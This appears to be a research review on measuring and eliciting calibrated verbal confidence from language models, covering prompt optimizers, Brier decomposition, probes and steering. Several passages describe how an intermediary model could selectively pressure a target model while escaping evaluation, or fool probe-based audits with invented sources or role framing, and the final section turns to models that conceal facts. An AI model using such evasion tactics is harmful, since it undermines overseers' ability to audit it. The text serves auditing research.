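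Guo and colleagues found that a model gives way more easily on some questions than on others. An intermediary with a single target model has no users to sort, but it might learn to press hard on those questions and leave most others alone. If it moved confidence by 50 points on 2% of questions, the average would change by one point, and most evaluations would miss it.

The tactics would probably differ, however. Williams and Carroll's models had to win a user's approval, so telling people what they wanted to hear worked. An intermediary rewarded for the confidence figure a target model reports must get that model to defer, so a firm assertion or an invented expert should work better than praise. With a model, unlike a person, experimenters can also erase the conversation and ask the same question a hundred times, with and without the intermediary's text. Comparing the results question by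 question would expose even rare targeting.

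## Prompts optimized for calibrated confidence

An intermediary's reward can come from checking the target model's reported confidence against the right answer. This gives the intermediary its best reason to elicit accurate reports, because a firm assertion or an order to "report 95%" loses points whenever the answer is wrong. Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling*, built a prompt optimizer that uses such a check. With GPT-5 as the optimizer and GPT-4.1 as the target model, both the task score and the Brier score improved on all three tasks. But better answers also improve the Brier score, so some arithmetic is needed to tell whether the confidence reports became more informative.

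### How the optimizer gets its feedback

Reflective Prompt Tuning (RPT) imitates how a professional prompt writer works. GPT-4.1 answers every question in a training set of 123 to 500 questions, depending on the task, and states its confidence in each answer from 0 to 1. Another model compares each wrong answer with the right one and writes up to three diagnoses, such as "wrong bridge entity". A clustering step groups the diagnoses into 10 or 20 topics and drops the minor ones. The optimizer then receives a report with the task score, average confidence, Brier score and recurring failures, and rewrites the prompt.

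The optimizer also receives all the earlier reports. One edit can raise the task score but worsen the Brier score, and another may take several rounds to help. The earlier reports let the optimizer detect that a failure has persisted through three rewrites. At the end, RPT tests the candidate prompts on separate development questions and picks the one with the best combination of task score and Brier score.

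The feedback on confidence targets overconfidence but not underconfidence. The diagnosing model receives only wrong answers, so it can never flag a right answer given with 40% confidence. The optimizer's instructions also equate better calibration with less overconfidence. GPT-4.1 did need to be less confident, since it started close to certainty on two of the tasks, but lowering the figure for every answer, right or wrong, would also reduce overconfidence.

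The comparison method, GEPA-C, is GEPA with confidence figures added to its optimizer's input. It still chooses prompts mainly by task score. HotPotQA questions require combining facts from several passages, LiveBench-Math consists of math problems, and Formula involves calculations on financial data. Scores are accuracy in percent for HotPotQA and Formula, and a task score for LiveBench-Math. The first row for each task shows the starting prompts, and the rows below it show the final prompts from each optimizer.

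| Task | Optimizer | GEPA-C score | RPT score | GEPA-C Brier | RPT Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | None (starting prompt) | 57.6 | 55.5 | .410 | .438 |
| HotPotQA | GPT-5 | 66.8 | 68.4 | .296 | .241 |
| HotPotQA | GPT-5-mini | 65.6 | 65.2 | .309 | .309 |
| HotPotQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.0 | 65.8 | .306 | .326 |
| HotPotQA | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 66.4 | 64.6 | .325 | .346 |
| LiveBench-Math | None (starting prompt) | 40.1 | 58.1 | .543 | .347 |
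| LiveBench-Math | GPT-5 | 42.2 | 70.5 | .519 | .174 |
| LiveBench-Math | GPT-5-mini | 40.1 | 65.6 | .543 | .287 |
| LiveBench-Math | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9 | 70.4 | .475 | .244 |
| LiveBench-Math | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 45.6 | 64.9 | .484 | .311 |
| Formula | None (starting prompt) | 73.5 | 72.3 | .262 | .272 |
| Formula | GPT-5 | 75.5 | 84.0 | .246 | .129 |
| Formula | GPT-5-mini | 72.5 | 74.0 | .260 | .256 |
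| Formula | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.5 | 74.0 | .255 | .239 |
| Formula | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 74.5 | 73.5 | .255 | .262 |

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues credit RPT's results partly to its use of calibration in choosing the final prompt, but the table only weakly supports this explanation. With either Gemini optimizer, GEPA-C did better than RPT on HotPotQA by both measures. The two methods also started from different prompts, whose scores were 18 points apart on LiveBench-Math. In 11 of 12 cases, RPT's final task score is identical to its score in the paper's separate comparison of task performance. Either the confidence signals rarely changed which prompt won, or the two comparisons share the same runs. In both cases, the results don't isolate the effect of those signals.

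### What goes into a Brier score

Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $c$. The expected squared gap is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

Only the first term depends on $c$, and it reaches zero only at $c=p$, which is why the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. Many natural-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, a model with a 70% chance of being right would have an expected penalty of 0.42 if it reported 70% confidence and only 0.30 if it reported 100%.

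The same formula gives the score of a model that states the same confidence for every question, where $p$ is now the model's accuracy. A model that always states its own accuracy scores $p(1-p)$, and one that always says 100% scores $1-p$. At 70% accuracy these scores are 0.21 and 0.30, and at 90% they are 0.09 and 0.10. Raising accuracy from 70% to 90% therefore cuts the Brier score by more than half in both cases, even though the stated confidence still doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong.

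A standard decomposition separates the two kinds of improvement. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, uses it to work out where a forecaster's advantage comes from. Group the answers by stated confidence. Let $w_k$ be the share of answers given at confidence $c_k$, and let $a_k$ be the accuracy within that group. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(c_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(a_k-p)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

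*Reliability*, despite its name, is an error and should be low. It is a squared relative of ECE. *Resolution* should be high, because it measures how far accuracy differs between answers given at different confidence levels. *Uncertainty* depends only on how often the model is right. Applied to the earlier example of a model that gets seven of ten questions right, the decomposition looks like this:

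| Stated confidence | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% every time | 0.063 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.273 |
| 70% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.210 |
| 90% on the seven right answers, 30% on the three wrong | 0.034 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.034 |
| 100% on five easy questions (all right), 40% on five hard ones (two right) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.120 |

An instruction to "report 70%" changes only reliability, which is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. Eliciting the model's own confidence should raise resolution, which is how well stated confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. But resolution can also rise because the intermediary has judged how hard each question is.

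*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) shows that calibration error can be misleading without this split. It compares the stated confidence of small Qwen models, after rescaling, with how often ten sampled answers agreed on 842 questions. Stated confidence had a lower ECE (0.033 against 0.068), but half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score. Stated confidence looked well calibrated mostly because it stayed near the models' average accuracy of 28%.

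### How much of the gain comes from better answers

The table compares RPT's runs with GPT-5 as the optimizer to the scores of two hypothetical models with the same accuracy. The last two columns aren't in the paper, but follow from its accuracy figures and the formula above.

| Task | Accuracy or task score | Published Brier score | If confidence were always 100% | If confidence always equaled accuracy |
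|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, before | 55.5% | .438 | .445 | .247 |
| HotPotQA, after | 68.4% | .241 | .316 | .216 |
| Formula, before | 72.3% | .272 | .277 | .200 |
| Formula, after | 84.0% | .129 | .160 | .134 |
| LiveBench-Math, before | 58.1 | .347 | .419 | .243 |
| LiveBench-Math, after | 70.5 | .174 | .295 | .208 |

GPT-4.1's initial Brier scores on HotPotQA and Formula were almost exactly what they would have been if it had always reported 100% confidence. If it had continued to report 100% as its answers improved, its score would have fallen by about 0.13 on HotPotQA and 0.12 on Formula. The scores actually fell by 0.197 and 0.143, so by this estimate, better answers explain about two thirds of the improvement on HotPotQA and four fifths on Formula.

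Some of the "better answers" on HotPotQA are also better formatted. The optimized prompt instructs the target model to copy the shortest matching phrase from the passage, to write "100" where the passage has "about 100", and to drop prefixes such as "City of" in certain cases. A model that gave the right city in the wrong form, at 99% confidence, was overconfident only about whether its wording would match the answer key.

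The optimized HotPotQA prompt also sets the confidence figures the target model should state: 0.85 when a single unambiguous phrase answers the question, about 0.55 when there are several possible forms or minor ambiguities, about 0.35 when the support is partial, and at most 0.25 when it is tenuous. This division of labor is sensible because the optimizer has seen the error rates and can supply the numbers, while the target model has to judge which description fits. The optimizer alone could improve reliability, but resolution would improve only if the descriptions separated right answers from wrong ones.

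There is little sign that they did. A model with 68.4% accuracy that always stated 85% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.244, close to the published 0.241. GPT-4.1 may well have used the lower steps too, in a mixture that gives the same score, but the result is about what one would expect if it had found nearly every answer unambiguous. Always stating 68% would have given a better score of 0.216.

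Formula's final score was 0.129, slightly below the constant report's 0.134. Since reliability can't be negative, a score below $p(1-p)$ means resolution is at least as large as the difference between the two. Here the difference is tiny, totaling about 1.1 points of squared error over the 200 test questions, where a single wrong answer at 100% confidence adds one point.

LiveBench-Math has the most promising result, 0.174 against about 0.208. However, the 0.208 benchmark is based on the task score, which averages over four kinds of math problem and may not equal the share of correct answers. If that share were 77.5%, reporting the same 77.5% confidence for every answer would also score 0.174. The test set also has only 122 questions. The confidence reports probably have some useful resolution, but 0.208 is too rough a benchmark to show how much.

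With any of the other three optimizers, RPT's scores stay above $p(1-p)$ on every task. All of GEPA-C's scores also stay above $p(1-p)$. On Formula, GPT-5-mini's final RPT prompt scored 0.256, while always reporting 100% confidence would have scored 0.260.

A score above $p(1-p)$ doesn't prove that the reports are uninformative. A model with 68.4% accuracy that states 100% on every right answer and 90% on every wrong one would have a Brier score of 0.256, worse than either RPT's or the constant report's. Yet its confidence would perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones, and a user who learned to distrust "90%" would catch every error. RPT's published figures could come from reports that rank answers well but are overconfident, or from reports that barely rank them at all. An AUROC would help distinguish these cases, but Fatahi Bayat and colleagues don't report one.

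A clearer result comes from training the target model's weights. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a version of HotPotQA with some of the relevant passages removed. Rewarding only correctness gave 63.0% accuracy, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with that accuracy would get the same Brier score and AUROC by always claiming certainty. Adding a Brier score term to the reward gave 62.1% accuracy, a Brier score of 0.21 and an AUROC of 0.69. Better answers can't explain the lower Brier score, because accuracy didn't rise. Nor can a constant confidence report, which would have scored 0.235 at best.

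Even this isn't firm evidence that the model had learned to report something only it could know. A separate classifier trained to predict whether the model's answers were right reached an AUROC of 0.66, and anyone reading the question can see when a passage is missing.

### Showing a model its own record

In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the target model feedback on its own overconfidence. The model plays 50 rounds of a game with four-option questions from TruthfulQA, stating an answer and a confidence $c$ each time. A right answer scores $30\log_2(4c)$ points and a wrong one $30\log_2\big(4(1-c)/3\big)$. Confidence of 25%, the chance level, scores zero whether the answer is right or wrong. Confidence of 90% gains 55 points if the answer is right and loses 87 if it is wrong. The record of all 50 rounds then goes in front of each new question, followed by "Let's think step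 by step." This intermediary is a fixed procedure, with no optimizer searching for the wording.

Averaged over four models and three sets of questions, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.311 to 0.130 and accuracy rose from 63.5% to 77.4%. Most of the improvement came from the last five words of the prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning without the game lowered ECE to 0.166 and raised accuracy to 77.8%. Reasoning alone raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on grade-school math from 13% to 85%, because without it the model had been answering almost immediately.

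Fang and colleagues tested each part separately and report AUROC for every combination:

| Target model | Neither | Game record only | Step-by-step only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | .565 | .606 | .656 | .652 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .558 | .651 | .663 | .672 |
| o3-mini | .720 | .684 | .712 | .684 |
| gpt-oss-20B | .721 | .692 | .736 | .701 |
| Average | .641 | .658 | .692 | .677 |

On its own, the game record improved discrimination in the two models that had almost none and reduced it in the two that started with an AUROC above 0.7. When the models were already reasoning step by step, adding the record lowered the average AUROC from 0.692 to 0.677 but improved ECE from 0.166 to 0.130. The record seems to correct the average level of confidence while making the ranking slightly less accurate. On grade-school math, gpt-oss-20B was very well calibrated before the game, with an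 ECE of 0.011, and the record alone raised it to 0.049, as a blanket push toward lower confidence would.

A test of the scoring rule also suggests that the target model wasn't working out how to score well. Fang and colleagues replaced the logarithmic rule with one that adds $c-\tfrac14$ for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one. This rule isn't strictly proper, although they describe it that way. With a 60% chance of being right, the expected score is $0.2(c-\tfrac14)$, which is highest when the model claims maximum confidence. A model trying to score well should therefore have become overconfident, but ECE changed by only 0.011 on average. The record also includes a verdict after each round, such as "You are currently overconfident", which may matter more than the points. A record of 10 rounds worked about as well as one of 50. Fang and colleagues didn't try the natural controls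 of giving the model the verdict without the record, or another model's record.

The results include cases in which the comparison with a constant report is misleading. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard academic questions, Gemma with both parts had 60.5% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.288, well above the 0.239 of a constant report. Its confidence was still informative, with an AUROC of 0.725, but it was too high.

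### Models that start with only a few confidence figures

Before any reward can favor a well-chosen figure, the model has to state one. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers to math questions from three open models and found that fewer than 5% came with confidence below 50%, even though many were wrong. They call this starting distribution the *confidence prior*, and they argue that it slows learning. In reinforcement learning, the push toward a particular confidence figure is proportional to

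$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where $\pi_i$ is how often the model states that figure, $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating it and $J$ is the model's current average reward. Take a question that the model gets right 40% of the time, and suppose it says 95% on 99 attempts in 100 and 40% on the other. The push toward 40% is then about 25 times weaker than if it used the two figures equally often.

Wang and colleagues' remedy also changes the model's weights. They sample 50 answers to each training question and label each answer with the average of two numbers: the share of the 50 that were right, and 1 if this answer was right or 0 if it was wrong. If the model solves a question 40% of the time, its right answers get a label of 70% and its wrong ones 20%. They then fine-tune the model on a selection in which every label is equally common, before applying reinforcement learning.

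Fine-tuning alone made the model less confident on unfamiliar kinds of question, but also worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Calibration error fell from 46.9 to 25.5 on a 100-point scale, while AUROC, which measures this discrimination, fell from 65.7 to 61.2. When reinforcement learning followed, the same fine-tuning raised AUROC on both familiar and unfamiliar questions for all five reward schemes tested. With the scheme from Damani and colleagues, AUROC rose from 82.4 to 86.3 on math and from 69.4 to 71.3 on other questions.

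They also say that this scheme, without their fine-tuning, shifts the model between a few confidence values it often gives and doesn't teach it to separate right answers from wrong ones. In their training curves, ECE fell while AUROC stayed flat. In their final results, however, AUROC on math was 82.4 for the trained model and 71.9 for the original. The ordinary reward seems to improve discrimination somewhat, and the better starting point helps it do more. They also pool AUROC over whole benchmarks, so it doesn't show whether confidence differs between right and wrong attempts at the *same* question, which the labels were partly designed to teach.

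An intermediary trained by comparing eight texts would face the same obstacle, because a confidence figure that the target model rarely gives will seldom appear among the eight replies. The intermediary can get around this by naming lower figures in its text, as the optimized HotPotQA prompt does. The target model then has more figures to choose from, but it still has to match them to the appropriate answers.

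### Does any prompt improve the ranking?

Average confidence is easy to correct without a new prompt, so a prompt deserves little credit for correcting it. *Platt scaling* adjusts every stated confidence using a single curve fitted to questions with known answers. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* found that it cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.419 to 0.042 on open-ended medical questions, while the best prompt reduced it only to 0.356. The curve doesn't change the order of the answers, so AUROC stayed the same. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also used a fitted curve to bring ECE below 0.04, for reports whose AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.60. RPT uses between 246 and 800 questions with known answers to write and choose its prompts, which is more than enough to fit such a curve. A fair baseline for an optimized prompt is therefore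 the original prompt with its confidence figures rescaled.

A few prompts do seem to improve the ranking. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) changed only the scale on which models report their confidence. On the usual scale of 0 to 100, each model's three most common figures made up 78% to 92% of its reports, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68% of questions. On a scale of 0 to 20, every model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better, while accuracy stayed stable. On a measure where 1 means that confidence reflects all the information implied by the model's answers, GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Gemini from 0.74 to 0.79.

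That gain is small but of the right kind, since one fixed change of scale adds no information about any particular question and the answers were about as accurate as before. However, the measure counts how often confidence exceeds a cutoff of 90% or 95%. Reports cluster near those values, so a new scale could move a whole cluster across the cutoff without improving the ranking elsewhere.

Asking for more thought has a larger effect in models that would otherwise answer at once. In Fang and colleagues' comparison, a prompt that made the model list relevant facts and reflect on them raised average AUROC from 0.641 to 0.683, close to the 0.692 for plain step-by-step reasoning. Nearly all of the gain came from Llama and Gemma. Both prompts also changed which answers were wrong, and the new errors may simply be easier to spot.

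Tone is less promising. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* reports that cues about attitude raised stated confidence and weakened its link to the probabilities the model assigned to its answers. An instruction to make the two agree had no significant effect on either.

A model's reported confidence can depend so much on how the prompt asks for it that it is unclear what an optimizer would be improving. Ghosh and colleagues asked the same small models to express confidence as a number, as a verbal label, and as a choice between answering and passing. The correlations between the results ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. In the third version, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored zero, so answering has a positive expected score when the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. The models reported at least 90% confidence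 on 13,121 of 15,000 occasions, but passed on 27% of those when offered the choice. An optimizer rewarded for one of these reports could improve it without changing the others.

An experimenter can separate better reports from better answers by holding the answers fixed. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) did this by writing an answer into the model's reply and letting the model add only the probability. When they inserted the model's own answer, the model's average confidence changed by at most 0.022, so the procedure itself affects the report very little. To apply this to RPT, an experimenter would have GPT-4.1 rate the same set of answers twice, once with the confidence instructions from the original prompt and once with those from the optimized prompt. Any rise in AUROC would then have to come from the reports.

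Kim and Kang's tests of five open models suggest that such a rise would be hard to achieve. The models' confidence in their own answers had an average AUROC of 0.70. But when Kim and Kang supplied either the correct answer or another model's plausible mistake, stated confidence barely distinguished the two. Much of that 0.70 may therefore come from the models recognizing which questions are hard.

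## Internal evidence of what stated confidence tracks

An intermediary can elicit confidence only if the target model has an estimate before anyone asks for one. Otherwise, better wording can only change which figure the model produces. Several groups have looked for such an estimate in a model's *activations*, the numbers each layer computes at each token (a word or part of a word). This requires access to the model's weights, so most of the evidence comes from open models with 3 to 27 billion parameters.

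### A signal that affects choices

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested whether confidence affects what a model does as well as what it writes. Four models, including GPT-4o, answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The researchers measured confidence in two ways. They took the probability of the chosen option and rescaled it using separate questions. They also showed the model its own answer in a new prompt and had it rate its confidence by picking one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The models then got the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

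GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. A ten-point rise in its probability-based confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 points. In all four models, the confidence class a model stated also helped predict abstention beyond what the probabilities could, even though it predicted correctness less well than they did.

To test for cause and effect, the researchers used *activation steering*, which adds a chosen vector to a model's activations as it runs. They averaged Gemma 3 27B's activations on 25 questions where it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, then subtracted its average activations on 25 questions where that preference was weak. Without steering, the model abstained 28.2% of the time. Adding the resulting vector at full strength cut this rate to 7.0%, and subtracting the vector raised it to 66.5%.

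They attribute 67% of this effect to confidence moving from the abstain option to the real answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. In practice these are hard to separate. Gemma picks whichever option has the highest probability, so moving probability away from the abstain option is almost the same as abstaining less. The vector was also derived from the model's preference for answering over abstaining, so it may partly encode that preference rather than confidence in the answer.

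The researchers also trained *probes*, simple models that predict some quantity from activations without changing them. Probes on Gemma's activations just before it answered explained 39% of the variation in the stated class and 58% in the probability-based measure. But the same activations predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.59, so a report could match this internal state perfectly and still be nearly useless for finding errors.

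### A value stored after the answer

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues asked whether a model works out its confidence when asked for it, or evaluates the answer earlier and stores the result. Each token in these models can draw only on earlier tokens, so activations at the line break right after an answer can't reflect a request that comes later. Steering Gemma 3 27B at that line break still changed the confidence it later stated, but steering at the next token had no effect.

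They then used *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. Replacing the activations of the answer's tokens with averages dropped stated confidence to the lowest class, and restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought part of it back. They also copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. Stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Swaps between two high-confidence questions caused only general disruption, so the line-break activations must carry information about confidence and not just the content of the answer.

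The path from the line break to the report is less clear. With a short prompt, blocking the last token before the report from drawing on the line break changed the report about 21% of the time, compared with about 10% when a neighboring token was blocked instead. Blocking access to the question and answer had no more effect than that control. With a longer prompt, blocking access to the line break made no difference, perhaps because the information traveled through the hundred or so tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues call storage the dominant route but not the only one.

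The stored value is also more than a copy of the answer's token probabilities. The probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while line-break activations explained 38%. Yet stated confidence was slightly worse than the probabilities at identifying right answers, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75.

### Why reports depart from accuracy

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models contain good information about their accuracy but fail to use it when stating their confidence. They studied three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one Qwen model, a probe read while the model was only solving problems predicted how often it would succeed over 50 attempts, with a correlation of 0.80. Another probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked only for its confidence. The two probes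 used nearly perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 would mean the same direction).

Two quantities can be related even if their directions are at right angles. In a table of people's heights and arm spans, for example, the columns are separate directions, but tall people still have long arms. The two probes were also trained under different prompts, and a different way of finding the directions gave a similarity of up to 0.26.

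That similarity dropped as low as −0.63 when a single prompt asked the model to rate its confidence and solve the problem. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the effort of working on a hard problem gets mistaken for confidence. But their prompt asks for the confidence rating first, and they read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The request to solve the problem therefore seems enough to lower the similarity.

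Their remedy first uses the accuracy probe to set a target confidence for each question, say 40%. They then steer the model by the amount that made it state 40% on average in earlier tests. The table gives calibration error on math problems, on a 100-point scale.

| Model | Token probability | Stated confidence | Stated confidence after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 14.9 | 3.7 |
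| Mistral 7B | 73.5 | 35.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.0 | 36.0 | 10.7 |

Steering brings stated confidence close to accuracy, but the estimate comes from the probe and the model only repeats it. Printing the probe's estimate directly should work about as well. The scores also compare averages over 50 confidence reports and 50 solutions per question, so they can't show whether confidence differs between right and wrong attempts at the same question.

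Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, found a more direct sign that stated confidence can fail to track correctness. They took wrong answers that two 3-billion-parameter models had given confidently and replaced them with the right ones, and in some cases stated confidence fell sharply. They traced the excess confidence in such cases to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Replacing those components' activations with fixed averages cut one Llama model's calibration error from 0.570 to 0.018.

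The Brier score after that change was 0.161, about what a model with 20% accuracy would get by always stating 20% confidence. Because the change gives the components the same activations on every question, it may have made the reports nearly constant. Steering the same components at a moderate strength gave a somewhat better Brier score of 0.146 but a higher calibration error of 0.063.

### Agreeing with a signal that may be wrong

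Another approach is to train a model's stated confidence to match an internal signal. In *Direct Confidence Alignment*, Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues (2025) use the probability the model gives to the letter of its chosen answer. If the model answers B with a probability of 62% but states 95%, they copy the response, replace 95% with 62%, and use DPO to make the edited version more likely than the original, regardless of whether B is correct.

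This worked for one of three models. Averaged over four sets of questions, the gap between stated confidence and token probability fell from 9.9 points to 5.0 in Gemma 2 9B, but rose from 23.0 to 48.9 in Mistral 7B and from 38.7 to 44.0 in Llama 3.2 3B. Mistral also became less accurate on all four sets. Gemma's stated confidence and token probabilities were both mostly between 90% and 100% before training, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that training may only have reinforced its tendency to state high numbers.

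After training, Gemma got 61% of the TruthfulQA questions right, and its two confidence figures differed by an average of only five points. If both stayed above 90%, they agreed closely but were about 30 points too high. In Miao and Ungar's models, token probability was far worse calibrated than stated confidence, so training the reports to match it would have made them less accurate. A report can match an internal signal and still mislead the user, and the only way to tell which signal reports should match is to check the signals against correct answers.

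### Ratings and comparisons

Asking a model for a number may hide much of the signal. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small models that, when asked for a percentage, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Larger models have a milder version of this problem. In *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025), Zhang, Ding and colleagues showed the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL slightly altered versions of a photograph and asked how confident it was that each contained a dog. It nearly always replied 0, 5 or 95. When they showed it two versions and asked whether the second was less likely to contain a dog, its replies followed the difference between its internal scores much more closely. It often missed a real decrease but wrongly reported one only when the two scores were close.

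Comparisons also help identify right answers. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, showed models pairs of questions with their own answers and asked which answer they were more confident in. They turned the results into scores as one would rank chess players. In one version, the model prefers question $i$ to question $j$ with probability

$$\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j},$$

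so a question with a score of 3 beats one with a score of 1 three times out of four. Across five models and 14 sets of questions, these scores did 3.5% better on average than direct ratings on a measure of how accurate a model is when it can skip the questions it is least confident about.

Asking a model which of two answers it is more confident in makes manipulation harder for an intermediary, because an instruction such as "report 70%" doesn't determine which answer to choose. A general push toward caution would therefore gain the intermediary little. An intermediary that can judge difficulty could still tell the model which answer to choose. Comparisons also give only a ranking, which someone must convert into probabilities using questions with known answers.

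### Does the question create the report?

These results assume that the model has an estimate to recover. Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that it is plausible but unproven that language models have degrees of confidence. Even if they do, the methods used to measure that confidence may not measure it accurately. A stronger version of this doubt is that a model constructs its confidence figure in response to the question, and a different question would produce a different figure that is equally the model's own.

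Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, provide the best evidence for this view, although they studied feelings rather than confidence. They tracked four states, including happiness and interest, in eight models over 100 conversations per model. At each turn, they asked the model to rate a state from 0 to 9 and compared the rating with a probe of that state before and after the question. Where the two were positively and significantly related, the probe explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings before the question and 13.6% after it. The question typically shifted the probe reading by 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as much.

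Part of the closer match after the question may be built in, because the probe reads the same activations that are about to produce the rating. The ratings were also often more closely related to the probe for a different feeling than to the probe for the feeling being rated, and they changed little when the question was about the user's feelings. In Ghosh and colleagues' small models, stated confidence hardly correlated across three ways of asking, which also fits the constructed view.

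The swap experiment counts against the idea that the model builds its confidence from scratch on request. If it did, activations formed before the request shouldn't carry one question's confidence over to another. But the two findings are compatible. A later question can't change activations at earlier tokens, so it can't erase a value stored there and can only affect whether the model uses it. Models may use a stored value when reporting confidence in a short factual answer but not when reporting happiness.

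A stored confidence value is not necessarily self-knowledge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate, depends causally on the state it describes, and can't be inferred from the model's earlier output. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) also requires a causal link. Kumaran and colleagues' result meets the causal requirement, but the information at the line break comes from the answer, and the model might evaluate anyone's answer in the same way. Such an evaluation would be enough for an intermediary to get better error warnings, but it is a weaker basis for eliciting admissions about hidden goals or past actions.

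### Auditing an intermediary from the inside

Suppose an intermediary's text lowers a target model's stated confidence from 80% to 50%. If a probe's estimate of the model's chance of being right stays at 80%, the text has probably changed only what the model says. A drop in that estimate would mean the text has changed more than the model's report.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested a probe of this kind on a model trained to forecast news events. The probe was better calibrated than stated confidence, with an error of 0.044 against 0.093, but no better at separating right forecasts from wrong ones (AUROC 0.756 and 0.758). Rescaling the stated confidence might therefore have closed the calibration gap. In the larger GLM-4.5-Air, the probe was more informative than stated confidence (AUROC 0.783 against 0.691), so better elicitation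 could improve the model's reports, provided the model can use the information the probe finds. Kumaran and colleagues could decode confidence from several tokens at which steering had no effect, so a model doesn't always use a signal that a probe can read.

The more useful test for auditing removed one news article at a time from the prompt. In 107 of the 460 cases where this clearly changed the forecast probability, the written reasoning didn't change beyond normal variation. The probe moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of those cases, so it can detect influences that the model's explanation leaves out.

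A probe can't distinguish good evidence from bad. When Sarfati and colleagues inserted a made-up article, the model adopted the false evidence on most questions, and across both experiments the probe's reading tended to move with the forecast. An intermediary that invented a source could therefore lower both the stated confidence and the probe's reading, and an audit comparing them would show agreement.

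The text can also change what the probe measures. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual answers from false ones. They then replayed a conversation in which the model appears to preach the spiritual power of chakras. Afterward, the probe rated false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones, but still worked on basic science. This happened even though they had trained the probe to withstand an instruction to give opposite answers. Larger models shifted more than small ones, and stories presented as fiction had little effect. An intermediary that gives the target model a role could therefore reverse a probe's ratings on the topic at issue, and a check using general questions would miss it.

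An experimenter can partly solve this by reading the probe at the line break after the target model answers, and only then adding the intermediary's text and asking for confidence. The text can't affect the earlier reading, so the reports under every wording are compared with the same reading. Any improvement in the match then comes from changes in the reports, although the intermediary may still be supplying its own judgment of the answer.

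When the intermediary's advice has to come before the answer, the experimenter needs to test whether the probe predicts correct answers on the same topics with the intermediary's text present, and keep the probe out of the reward. Otherwise, the intermediary could learn wording that shifts both the probe's reading and the model's reported confidence, whether or not the answer is right.

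## Drawing honest answers from models known to conceal

Researchers who already know what a model is hiding can count two things that an ordinary auditor can't: how often a guilty model admits the fact, and how often an innocent model makes the same admission. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how far an admission should shift the odds of guilt:

$$\frac{P(\text{guilty}\mid\text{admission})}{P(\text{innocent}\mid\text{admission})} = \frac{P(\text{guilty})}{P(\text{innocent})}\times\frac{P(\text{admission}\mid\text{guilty})}{P(\text{admission}\mid\text{innocent})}.$$

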